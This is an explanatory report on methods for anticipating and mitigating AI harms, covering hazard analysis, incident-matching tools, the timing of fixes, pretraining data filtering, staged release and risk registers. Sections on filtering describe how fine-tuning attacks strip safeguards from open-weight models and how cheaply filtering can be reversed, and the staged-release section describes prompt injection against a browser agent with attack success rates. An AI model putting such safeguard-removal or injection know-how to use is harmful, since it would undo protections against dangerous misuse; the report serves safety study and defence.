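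Multiplying the scores can mislead. A failure that could kill someone but almost never happens (10 × 1 × 4) gets the same 40 as a frequent nuisance (2 × 10 × 2), so the team should also look at severity on its own. Before there is a model, the score for occurrence is also a guess. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), which applies FMEA to software that looks for tumours in scans, suggests that an analyst without details of a model's robustness should assume it is unreliable and see which steps in the clinic would catch its mistakes. The analyst can then identify a danger that does not depend on the exact error rate, such as a treatment decision made without an experienced specialist having reviewed the images.

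System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from losses and works back to the interactions that could cause them. Analysts first ask what the people involved value and could lose, and which states of the system (hazards) could lead to those losses. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom and what feedback comes back. For each instruction, they consider what would happen if it were missing, wrong or badly timed. Finally, they work out what could cause each of the unsafe failures they find, which STPA calls unsafe control actions.

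In the hospital, one possible loss is the loss of a patient's recovery, and the hazard is that the patient leaves a bed too soon. The software supplies predictions, managers set the rules for using them, and ward staff release the beds. Staff could release a bed while the patient still needs it, or keep it occupied while an emergency patient waits. One cause might be that ward staff never hear which patients came back a week later, so they can't correct their trust in the software. FMEA could easily miss this, because each component might be working as intended.

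In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues tried both methods on a text-to-image product, which generates pictures from written prompts. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 people who had developed or evaluated such models. They then analysed three parts: how a team prepares the training data, how the model fits into a product with filters, and how a filmmaker uses the product to make a storyboard. The lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each method for each part, or roughly 60 to 70 hours in all, on top of the workshops and interviews.

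The researchers report more than 50 potential failures and hazards. Across the three parts, they counted 47 failure modes from FMEA and 47 unsafe control actions from STPA, with some overlap. In the data stage, 12 of the 22 failure modes had clear social or ethical implications, although neither method has a step devoted to ethics. For example, a filter meant to remove text in other languages could also remove new English words or words that only some social groups use. Since new words often come from marginalised groups, the finished product might then serve artists from those groups badly. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had discussed this failure before.

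STPA also found problems inside the company. The team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late, or the product team might never see what the output filter was blocking. A review of the model alone would find neither problem. Rismani and colleagues recommend starting STPA before FMEA, because the relations between parts of a system are often harder to change later than the parts themselves.

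The study has no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the same harms the researchers would have found by brainstorming for 60 hours. They checked their results mainly against published work, which can show that a failure is plausible but not that it is likely. None of the researchers had ten or more years of experience in safety engineering, and they describe the analysis as a proof of concept.

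Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). After an introduction of about five minutes to each method, the interviewees liked the methods' structure but doubted that their companies had the skills or incentives to use them. One product manager thought companies would need to "hire an entirely new type of person". Others asked how either method could work for a model with no defined application, or with many.

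Hazard analysis also can't settle every objection to a system. In the same paper, Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. FMEA or STPA might make it slightly safer, but neither addresses the objection that gender classification shouldn't be automated at all. Teams have to raise that objection separately, preferably before they spend 60 hours analyzing failure modes.

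### Searching past incidents and generating new harms

Harm lists often fail because they are vague. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) includes the instructions for a tool that adds one AI-written risk at a time to a team's online whiteboard. Each risk must be under ten words and explain how the harm happens. The instructions give "Creates bias in the system" as a bad answer and "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good one. People could usefully follow the same rule without the tool.

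AHA!, which Buçinca and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses language models to generate examples of how an AI system could harm particular stakeholders in a given deployment scenario. The examples are vignettes, short invented stories about the system going wrong. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) groups AHA! with other tools that use structured internal reasoning to produce a varied set of harms. For HEROS, such a tool might describe a patient whose family learns at noon that the patient will lose the bed by evening. The team would still have to judge whether this invented story could happen.

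While a developer is prototyping an application, Farsight compares the text of their prompt with reports of real incidents and retrieves the most similar ones. The developer can then explore and edit uses, stakeholders and harms that the tool generates. In the user study in *Farsight* (2024), 42 participants produced 895 distinct harms, writing some themselves and selecting or editing others that the tool had generated. Three raters scored each harm for likelihood and severity on four-point scales, and their scores could differ widely. For example, they scored the likelihood that an email tool might leak other users' data as 3, 1 and 2. If raters disagree this much, a risk priority number for an unbuilt system is probably much less precise than it looks.

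*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to match new products with past failures. The system uses 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public database, and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new technology products. A user describes a planned product, and RiskLens goes through three steps.

First, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classifies the product by eight features, such as its type of technology, field of application and scale. The system has already classified every incident this way. Next, the system scores each incident for relevance and picks the top five. Finally, a language model explains how each of these might apply, writes a scenario for the new product, and suggests mitigations. The user also sees ratings for likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and can change them.

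The relevance score combines matching features with similar wording:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident fall into the same category for that feature, and 0 if they don't. The variable s is the similarity of the two descriptions. The β values are weights learned in training, b is a constant, and the function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A match in the type of technology has the largest weight, 1.178, followed by the field of application at 1.058. A match in how people interact with the product, for example by voice or text, has the smallest, 0.489.

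Tang and colleagues trained the formula on 50,000 pairs of products and incidents that GPT-4o had rated for relevance. They tested it on 50 other products by comparing its top five incidents with those of a simpler system that used only similarity of wording. GPT-4o, which was not told which system had picked which incident, chose the formula's pick in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For a digital wallet, the formula found a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations and account information. The simpler system found a dispute over the training data of an image generator.

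This figure is weakened because GPT-4o both supplied the training labels and judged the results. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, and a second researcher verified those judgements. This check helps, but it would be more convincing if done by people who had not designed the system.

In a separate user study, 21 graduate students and researchers with some experience of AI drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used RiskLens, and then revised the diagram. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including clarity, completeness and confidence. One participant said that an early judgement had been "just like a gut feeling" until they found reasons for it in the incident reports. The study had no control group, and no independent raters assessed the plans. Participants spent up to two hours thinking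 about risk, and might have preferred their second plan even without the software.

The participants also said the eight features left out things such as vulnerable groups, differences in national law and safeguards already in place. Tang and colleagues turned these comments into 13 more features and retrained the formula. GPT-4o then rated the formula's choices above the simpler system's in 224 of 245 comparisons, or 91.4%. The increase from 86.2% is hard to interpret because the researchers had also used the participants' comments to rewrite the judge's criteria. Both percentages measure how relevant a language model rated the incidents, not how many harms a team using RiskLens would foresee or avert.

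One of the failures in the test is relevant to HEROS. For a business-intelligence product, the simpler system found that the company naviHealth had used AI to deny insurance cover for care after a hospital stay, reportedly to some patients who still needed it. GPT-4o preferred this case to the formula's choice. It would give a hospital team a real example of something very close to its unsupported insurance use, and a good reason to give that use more than one line. Whether the team saw the case would depend on how the software ranked it, so it is worth reading past the top five results.

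### What each method misses

The studies did not test the methods on the same product, so a comparison has to rest on how the methods work and how much effort they reportedly took.

| Method | What the team needs first | What it gets | Effort | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting uses and people | A purpose, users and a setting | Harms to each group and first mitigations | At least one session for each activity | Anything that nobody present thinks of |
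| AI Mismatch matrices | One defined task and some knowledge of the data | A view of whether the task is feasible and which errors matter | Team discussion, with more work where data are uncertain | Misuse and privacy |
| FMEA | A list of steps or functions | A ranked list of failures, causes and checks | 10 to 12 hours for each part in the text-to-image study | Harm from a system whose parts all work |
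| STPA | A sketch of who controls what | Unsafe actions and safety requirements | Also 10 to 12 hours for each part | Objections to the purpose itself |
| RiskLens | A product description | Past incidents, scenarios and suggested mitigations | Sessions of 1.5 to 2 hours in the user study | Harms that nobody has reported |

Sorting uses naturally comes first, because the team has to think of a use before it can apply the other methods to it. The matrices can then show which uses deserve the 10 to 12 hours that a hazard analysis takes. It probably makes sense to search past incidents after the team has written its own list, as the participants in the RiskLens study did with their diagrams, because otherwise people may stop at the harms that the software suggests.

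More time and better software will not fully make up for leaving people out of the analysis. Several practitioners interviewed by Rismani and colleagues worried about who took part when a company defined its risks. An AI ethicist said the team came from varied backgrounds but still could not speak for a global population. Software can widen the discussion, but language models learn from what people have written, and public databases contain only reported incidents.

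Affected people can supply facts that no prompt will produce. Someone who left hospital early to avoid a bill can explain why the record shows a short stay, and a ward nurse can say whether staff would feel able to overrule a prediction. Affected people can also change what the team counts as a loss. In the text-to-image study, the artists talked about creativity, efficient work and their reputations, and Rismani and colleagues built the list of losses for STPA partly from those values. The artists did not carry out the analysis themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that the analysis does not capture their opinions directly.

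Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali argue in *ECHO* for including people without technical expertise, because experts may consider too narrow a range of harms and overlook everyday consequences that laypeople may notice. Their method gives human participants and a language model short scenarios about a biased system and asks which harms could follow for a particular stakeholder. They tried it on disease diagnosis and hiring, and found that the harms people associated with a given bias varied with the setting. The responses are perceptions of what might happen, so they can add harms to a team's list but don't show which ones are likely.

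Laypeople who read a scenario about a patient online are quick to recruit and may notice some harms that experts miss, but they may know nothing about that hospital or illness. A team that needs to know how a decision works in practice has to talk to people who have been through it.

Consulting people outside the team takes time. A product manager told Rismani and colleagues that the people with the right expertise are usually outside the team, so the company has to find them, explain the project and then help them contribute. Many interviewees wanted to do participatory work but could do it only when resources allowed. A team can still start small. Microsoft accepts conversations with domain experts, focus groups and shadowing as evidence that a system suits its purpose, and a team could use the same sessions to ask about harms. For HEROS, an afternoon with a few recent patients and a discharge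 nurse would probably be more useful than another round of brainstorming among the developers.

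## Is it better to act on early foresight or to mitigate later?

A team with a list of possible harms has to decide which ones to act on before it builds anything. Acting early may mean paying for a safeguard against a harm that would never have happened. The team will know more about the system if it waits, but the fix may cost more and people may get hurt in the meantime.

David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't predict its effects. Once the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city planner in 1900 could have kept cars off most streets without much trouble, but had little reason to expect traffic jams or suburbs. A planner in 1970 could see both, but by then people had bought houses an hour's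 drive from their jobs.

Even Smith and colleagues, who urge teams to start early, accept that foresight has limits. Their list of harms includes "unpredictable but real downstream harms" from unintended uses.

How much the dilemma matters in machine learning depends on how badly people predict harms and how much work late changes take. People can often name a harm in advance, but they seem to judge its size and likelihood poorly. The work needed for a late change varies widely, depending mainly on what the team has to redo. So a team should generally act early on harms that would be hard to reverse, and can reasonably leave many of the others until it has something to test.

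### What researchers predicted

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 statements and found that their average length was 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable", and in theoretical subjects about a quarter did. The statements devoted more words to positive consequences than to negative ones. A year later NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist.

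In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a random sample of 300 statements and counted the subjects. Bias came up in 24% of them, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10%, and jobs and working life in 6%. Another 6% discussed the media, mostly misinformation. Some authors described only benefits, and others added a line at the end saying that someone might misuse the method. A few were much more careful and worked through a specific case, such as parole decisions.

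These counts show what authors were willing to write, which may be less than they could foresee. They had already finished the research and wanted the conference to accept it. Nanayakkara and colleagues also cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on the statement. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It listed fraudulent academic essays as a possible misuse more than two years before ChatGPT came out. That was good foresight, although a school could not have used it to predict how many students would cheat or when.

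Five years later, *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) still found that AI music researchers often left out ethics statements or wrote them without engaging with the ethics of their work. Better tools can help people identify more harms. In the user study of *Farsight*, people who used the software came up with about four more harms on average than people who used a written guide. Raters scored the harms from both groups as similarly likely and severe.

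None of this research checked whether the predicted harms happened. No study appears to compare the harms developers predicted for a set of AI systems with what those systems later did. Public incident databases could supply part of the data, but *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) warns of reporting bias in them. The comparison would also be hard to interpret. If a team predicts a harm, adds a safeguard and sees no incident, the prediction may have been wrong or the safeguard may have worked.

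The closest record comes from environmental impact assessment, in which developers predict the effects of a road or power station before they build it. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) went back to 28 UK projects and examined 865 predictions. They could check only 488, of which 383 (79%) were accurate or nearly accurate. This is encouraging, but those 383 are only 44% of the full set.

A stricter Australian audit, which used only testable numerical predictions, found a lower average accuracy of 44%. Accuracy was 33% where the damage turned out worse than predicted, and 53% elsewhere. EIANZ's *dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, an article from a professional body in Australia and New Zealand, reports that only a handful of such studies exist and that their results are mixed. It says assessors rarely miss an impact completely but often over- or underestimate it.

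AI developers probably do worse than this because they have fewer precedents than road planners, who can look at thousands of existing roads. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), many experts thought a risk assessment before development could be useful, but several doubted that anyone could forecast a model's capabilities that early. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected estimates from 272 specialists, warns that its respondents are not proven forecasters and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

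### Do late fixes cost more?

Programmers have a well-known rule that a mistake costs far more to fix late in a project than early. It goes back to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who published it in 1976 and developed it in a 1981 textbook. In one common version of his figures, an error in the requirements costs 5 times as much to fix during design as at the start, 10 times as much during coding and 50 times as much during testing. The reasoning is that one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, along with the tests and manuals that go with them.

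In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) found surprisingly little evidence for the rule that issues become harder to resolve the longer they are left. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm, whose data came from large systems of the 1970s, and they found only nine sources based on real projects. Of the nine "studies" listed in a widely copied table, only one used real project data. The others included made-up examples and a pen-and-paper exercise.

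Menzies and colleagues then tested the rule on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in which programmers had logged their time by the minute. Requirements errors took a median of 13 minutes to fix when a programmer caught them in a requirements review, and 24 minutes when they survived until system testing. Even this increase was not statistically significant. They found a significant rise in only one comparison, from 8 to 24 minutes for planning errors that survived until unit testing, which is a factor of three and far below 50.

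These projects were not typical. All of them used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method with frequent reviews, developed and promoted by the employer of two of the researchers. Half of the projects lasted about two months or less, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation. More importantly, the records stop before delivery, so they can't show how much effort it takes to fix a mistake once customers have the product. The study is good evidence against a universal rule, but it doesn't show that late changes always take little effort.

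The likely explanation is that a late change takes more work when more of the project depends on the original decision. Modern tools let programmers change code quickly, so late changes are often small jobs. In a machine-learning project, raising the score at which a loan model refers an applicant to a human is similarly small. Replacing what the model predicts is a much bigger job, and the old rule could still hold there.

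Researchers may also not make a change even when it is feasible. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) followed papers that reviewers at another large conference, ICLR, had flagged for ethical concerns. They identified 446 that were rejected or withdrawn and later reappeared in public. In 217 of these, the papers' authors changed nothing related to the concern, and in another 153 they mainly changed the wording. They changed the data, methods or procedures in question in only 76 (17%).

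By the time of the review, most of these researchers had collected their data and run their experiments, so Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics check before the full paper. The result doesn't prove that an earlier check would have worked better. Some authors disagreed with the reviewer, and after a rejection nobody could hold them to their promises. The study also misses anyone who dropped a project because of a flag. Still, the result suggests that teams shouldn't put off a safeguard on the assumption that they will want to add it later.

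### Removing bias after training

Whether a team can correct bias late depends on where the bias is. Gonen and Goldberg, in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from text. Embeddings pick up stereotypes, so "nurse" may end up closer to "woman" than to "man". One popular remedy adjusted the numbers after training so that this difference disappeared. Gonen and Goldberg took 5,000 words that had leaned male or female before the correction, trained a simple classifier on 1,000 of them, and tested it on the rest. Even after the correction, the classifier was right 89% of the time, so the remedy had hidden the stereotype from the usual test without removing it. With a method that intervened during training, the classifier was right 97% of the time, which shows that acting earlier doesn't guarantee a better result.

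Late correction can also work well. Suppose a lender's model rejects creditworthy applicants from one group more often than those from another. The lender can adjust each group's cut-off score until the error rates match. Cruz and Hardt, in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), compared this approach with methods that act before or during training, using thousands of models trained on tabular data. None of the other methods they tested achieved a better combination of accuracy and equal error rates.

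But this method needs correct records of who was a sound applicant. In Microsoft's hospital example, low-income patients' past stays are the wrong measure of how long they needed a bed, so no cut-off could help them. The team has to notice a problem like that before it stops collecting data. A team could therefore wait until evaluation to correct unequal error rates, as long as it trusts its target.

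### Filtering dangerous data against adding safeguards later

The best experiments on timing concern dangerous knowledge in language models. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it processes huge amounts of text. A developer worried about biological weapons can remove the relevant text before pretraining, or train the model first and add safeguards afterwards. The choice matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model). Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and may be able to undo the safeguards.

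In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents related to hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, and filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking, which scrambles the way a finished model processes dangerous text, to models trained on unfiltered data.

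Before any attack, filtering had no clear advantage over circuit breaking. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, while filtering did slightly better when the model had to answer without seeing options. Neither did much damage to general abilities.

The difference appeared when the researchers tried to undo the safeguards. Attackers could usually defeat earlier techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

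Filtering didn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone pasted into the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, so O'Brien and colleagues got the best results by combining the two. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied that information.

Later work has made early intervention more effective. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For their largest model (1.8 billion parameters), an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered one on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models got larger.

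Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further in November 2026. They filtered out medical documents and then, at regular intervals during pretraining, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the documents they had removed. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed before the model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. These are the results for models with about 1 billion parameters:

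| Safeguard | When it acts | Medical text needed to undo it | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | Before pretraining | 0.10 million tokens | 1× |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | Before and after pretraining | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5× |
| Filtering tokens | During pretraining | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2× |
| Filtering documents, then suppression | Before and during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens | 20× |

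Unlearning, which here means trying to erase a subject from a finished model, added little to filtering, while suppression during pretraining added a lot.

But 20 times a small number can still be small. By a rough calculation, training a model of this size on 2 million tokens takes less than a minute on one modern AI chip. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report similarly low costs in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Leaving viral sequences out of the training data made their models worse at viral proteins but hardly affected performance on other proteins. Restoring the lost performance in the largest model cost up to about $80 in computing. They also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

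An attacker also needs suitable data and some skill, so filtering is still useful. It could stop somewho downloads a model and asks it questions, but it probably won't stop a competent group with a good dataset. The comparison therefore supports filtering over later safeguards for published weights, but filtering doesn't make a dangerous model safe to publish. A developer that keeps the weights private has more options later, because it can monitor requests, block accounts and replace the model.

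Filtering also has a downside on every project, whether or not the harm would have happened. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of the dangerous material but removed over 8% of the training data, and only 44% of what it removed was dangerous.

For some harms, removing all harmful material from the start of training can make a model less safe. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on safe text and introduced, at different points, harmful material rewritten with warnings and examples of refusals. With standard text generation, models given this material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were safest. Models trained only on safe text were the least safe when tested straight after pretraining, probably because a model needs some exposure to harmful requests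 to recognise and refuse them. However, introducing the material from the start was best when the developer also used special software to steer the model away from unsafe answers.

Rathi and Radford found no such problem with medical knowledge. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. The results may differ because the developers want to prevent different things. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A developer could reasonably filter out virology but still teach the model about harassment so that it can refuse to help with harassment.

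### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows how these findings affect a decision. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a team suspects that its system will cause a certain harm, and let:

- E be the cost of acting early, 40 (in thousands of dollars, say);
- q be the share of cases that early action would avert, 0.8;
- p be the probability that the harm arises if the team does nothing early;
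- L be the cost of fixing the problem later, 100;
- R be the damage done before the late fix, 200.

If the team waits, it can expect to lose p × (L + R). If it acts early, it pays E for certain and still faces the fifth of cases that early action fails to avert, so it can expect to lose E + p × (1 − q) × (L + R). Acting early is therefore cheaper when:

E < p × q × (L + R)

With these numbers, the two options cost the same when p = 40 / (0.8 × 300), or about 17%. At a probability of 10%, acting early costs 46 and waiting costs 30, so the team should wait. At 30%, acting early costs 58 and waiting costs 90. Changing one or two assumptions can move the break-even point a long way:

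| Assumption | Probability above which acting early pays |
|---|---|
| As above | 17% |
| Early action averts only 40% of cases | 33% |
| No damage before the late fix (R = 0) | 50% |
| No damage, and a late fix costs the same as an early one (R = 0, L = 40) | Never |
| Much greater damage (R = 4,000) | About 1% |

The row marked "Never" roughly matches the situation Menzies and colleagues found, in which a late fix takes about as much work as an early one and nobody outside the company has been hurt yet. For such a harm, the team might as well wait for the tests. R is often close to zero before release, so waiting until evaluation is much safer than waiting until customers complain.

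The answer also depends on who pays. If the public suffers all the damage and the company pays only for the fix, acting early breaks even for the company at a 50% chance of harm, but for society as a whole at 17%. A company that estimates a 30% chance would save money by waiting, but society would be worse off. Fines and lawsuits can narrow the gap by making the company pay for some of the damage.

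In the last row, acting early is better than mitigating later even if the harm is very unlikely. But the choice depends on whether the probability is 1% or 0.1%, and nobody can reliably tell these apart for a product that doesn't exist. A team could reasonably take precautions that require little effort without claiming to know the probability. The model is more useful for finding out which assumption matters than for producing an answer.

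The formula also leaves out harms that nobody foresaw, because the team can't assign a probability to something that isn't on its list. However good its early analysis was, the team needs to keep part of its budget for monitoring, handling complaints and a way to switch the system off.

Some harms can't be fixed later. A developer can't recall published weights, and compensation doesn't bring back someone who has died. For these harms, L is meaningless and R may keep growing, so it makes little sense to compare an early fix with a late one, and the team has to choose between preventing the harm and accepting it.

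Finally, the team may be able to cancel the project, which avoids the harm and the cost of either fix but gives up any benefit the system would have brought. Waiting is therefore somewhat more valuable while the system is still in testing, because the team may cancel after seeing the results. Amazon took this option when it dropped its résumé filter. The option is worth less once customers depend on the product.

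### Releasing a system in stages

Staged release is a compromise between acting on a guess and waiting for large-scale harm. The developer gives the system to a few people and watches what happens before deciding whether to add more. In the example above, suppose the team first releases to 5% of users, so that the damage before a fix falls from 200 to 10. The break-even probability then rises from 17% to about 45%, which makes waiting the better choice for many more harms. This works only if the problem appears among the first users and the team can still fix it or stop.

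The best-known early case in language models is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and outside researchers had been able to study how convincing the text was and how to detect it.

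It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any misuse. The absence of misuse could mean that OpenAI's original prediction was wrong, or that the wait gave people time to prepare. OpenAI also lost sole control of the schedule in August 2019, when two graduate students published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Although OpenAI could delay the next version, it couldn't take back any it had already released.

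A developer that runs the system on its own servers has more control. In August 2025, Anthropic began a trial of Claude for Chrome, an agent that clicks, types and fills in forms in a user's web browser. The main danger was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them. In Anthropic's tests before the trial, safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%, which is still high for software that can read someone's email. Anthropic limited the trial to 1,000 paying users and blocked the agent from some categories of site, such as financial services.

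Anthropic widened access in November and opened the extension to all paying subscribers in December. In November it reported that attacks on a newer model succeeded about 1% of the time in a different, more demanding test, and said this was still a meaningful risk. Much of the improvement may have come from the newer model and in-house testing, so the trial doesn't show how much the first 1,000 users contributed. But starting with only 1,000 users did limit how many people the agent could harm while one attack in nine still succeeded.

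A small trial can easily miss a harm. If a problem affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people will probably not reveal it. Early users may also notice problems that others would overlook. For example, people who pay for a new browser agent are likely to know more about computers than the average customer, and may be quicker to spot a suspicious action. Some harms, such as a flood of fake reviews or a fall in demand for translators, don't appear until a system is widely used. The developer therefore has to choose the first users with particular harms in mind, and decide beforehand what result would make it stop.

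Stages can also differ in what the system can do. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dangerous biological knowledge out of a model and then give trusted users a database containing what was removed. Most people would get the restricted version, and a vaccine laboratory could still do its work. If the company found a trusted user misusing the database, it could cut off that user's access without retraining the model. This only works while the company controls both the model and the database.

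A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to test the model beforehand. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it filtered some hazardous material out of the pretraining data and fine-tuned the model on biology and cybersecurity tasks to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. This kind of fine-tuning test can miss attacks that people invent later, but the developer gets some evidence while it can still decide not to publish.

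## How are harms and planned mitigations recorded, and what keeps a plan from lapsing?

A team can often foresee a harm long before it can do anything about it. The developers of HEROS, Microsoft's fictional hospital system, could guess in their first meeting that it would predict misleadingly short stays for poorer patients. But they couldn't compare predictions for richer and poorer patients until they had a model, perhaps a year later, when the person who raised the problem might have changed jobs. Smith and colleagues recommend recording delayed mitigations as planned work. This helps only if someone new to the project could carry out the plan from the record, and if someone will notice when the work hasn't been done.

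### Forms, statements and registers

In Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), the team lists harms in section 5. The main table has columns for the harm, the matching goal from the company's Standard, and "initial ideas for mitigations". In the worked example for low-income patients, the team promises to evaluate the data and the system's performance for this group and to reassess the design if it finds disparities. The plan is sensible, but the table has no column for who will do the evaluation, when it is due, or how large a disparity would trigger a reassessment.

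Other parts of the form fill some of these gaps. The team enters its planned release dates near the beginning, and later names the people who will oversee the system during and after deployment. It also marks which of the Standard's 17 goals apply, and must meet their requirements during development. A mitigation that matches a goal is therefore backed by a requirement, but if a harm matches no goal, the team is supposed to work out its own mitigation, which may be recorded only as a sentence in the third column.

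The form ends with a sign-off. At a minimum, the product manager verifies that the assessment is complete, and the reviewers confirm that people with different expertise worked on it. Because they sign before development begins, they approve a plan that nobody has carried out yet. Microsoft requires later updates, which can be used to check progress if someone compares the new version with the earlier commitments.

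NIST offers no form, but its framework covers two things that Microsoft's table leaves out. Under Manage 1.3, an organisation plans and documents its response to each high-priority risk, and NIST suggests identifying the resources and teams that will carry it out. Under Manage 1.4, the organisation documents the residual risks, noting which it has accepted, transferred or only minimally mitigated, and reports them to the organisations that buy or use the system. For example, if HEROS predicts emergency patients' stays poorly, a hospital needs to know before the software allocates their beds.

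Teams using the US defence department's toolkit write "statements of concern", some only a sentence or two long. In the version published online as Tradewind AI's *RAI Toolkit*, the team gives each statement an estimated impact and likelihood, a way of tracking its priority, and some options for mitigation. They also start to consider how to measure whether each mitigation is working. A separate Tradewind AI list of questions covers who tracks progress on the statements and who decides when to deactivate the system. Another question is whether the person in charge of changes has written procedures to keep things going "if they are replaced", since a plan that has to last a year can lapse when that person leaves.

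Many organisations also keep a risk register, a table from project management with one row for each risk. It can contain the same information as an assessment form. A team completes the form, gets it signed and returns to it at intervals, but keeps the register open throughout the project and can sort it by owner or deadline. The two work well together if the team copies every harm from the form into the register on the day it is signed.

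### A complete register entry

One unsupported use in Microsoft's example is hospital staff refusing to treat patients because HEROS predicts a full ward. The entry below shows how a team might record this harm. All the other details in the entry are invented.

| Field | Entry | What the field prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Admissions staff turn away or postpone a surgery patient because HEROS predicts a full ward, although a bed is free | An entry too vague to act on, such as "risk to patients" |
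| Cause | The admissions screen shows predicted occupancy as a single figure, without a margin of error or a count of free beds | A mitigation that leaves the cause in place |
| People affected | Patients waiting for surgery, especially emergency patients, whose stays are harder to predict | Testing the safeguard on the wrong cases |
| Severity | High: delay could cause permanent injury or death | Working on frequent nuisances first |
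| Likelihood | Medium: a guess based on talks with four nurses, to be revised after the test | Colleagues mistaking a guess for a measurement |
| Mitigation | Replace predicted occupancy on the admissions screen with the number of beds free now; have a senior doctor record the reason for every refusal | Good intentions with no work attached |
| Stage due | New screen by the end of model design; test passed during evaluation, before the hospital pilot on 1 September | Work that stays on the list until after release |
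| Owner | The lead designer, by name, with a named deputy; anyone leaving the project hands the entry over in a meeting | Each person assuming that someone else is doing it |
| Test of success | 20 admissions staff each handle 15 simulated cases in which a patient needs a bed, one is free, and a colleague mentions that HEROS predicts a full ward; pass if nobody refuses a patient | Declaring success because the screen has changed |
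| Residual risk | Staff may still act on the prediction under pressure; the hospital's medical director accepts this for the pilot only | Treating a reduced risk as a risk that has gone |
| If the mitigation fails or is late | The pilot starts with ward totals switched off for everyone; after release, one confirmed refusal has the same effect within a day | A missed deadline that has no consequences |

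The test produces 300 decisions. As a statistical rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 decisions, that limit is 1%. A hospital that faced this situation 500 times a year could therefore pass the test and still wrongly refuse up to five patients a year. The real figure could be higher, because the 300 decisions come from only 20 people, who know that it is a test and are not working a night shift in January. The entry therefore still has a residual risk after a pass, and the doctors' recorded reasons matter once the pilot begins.

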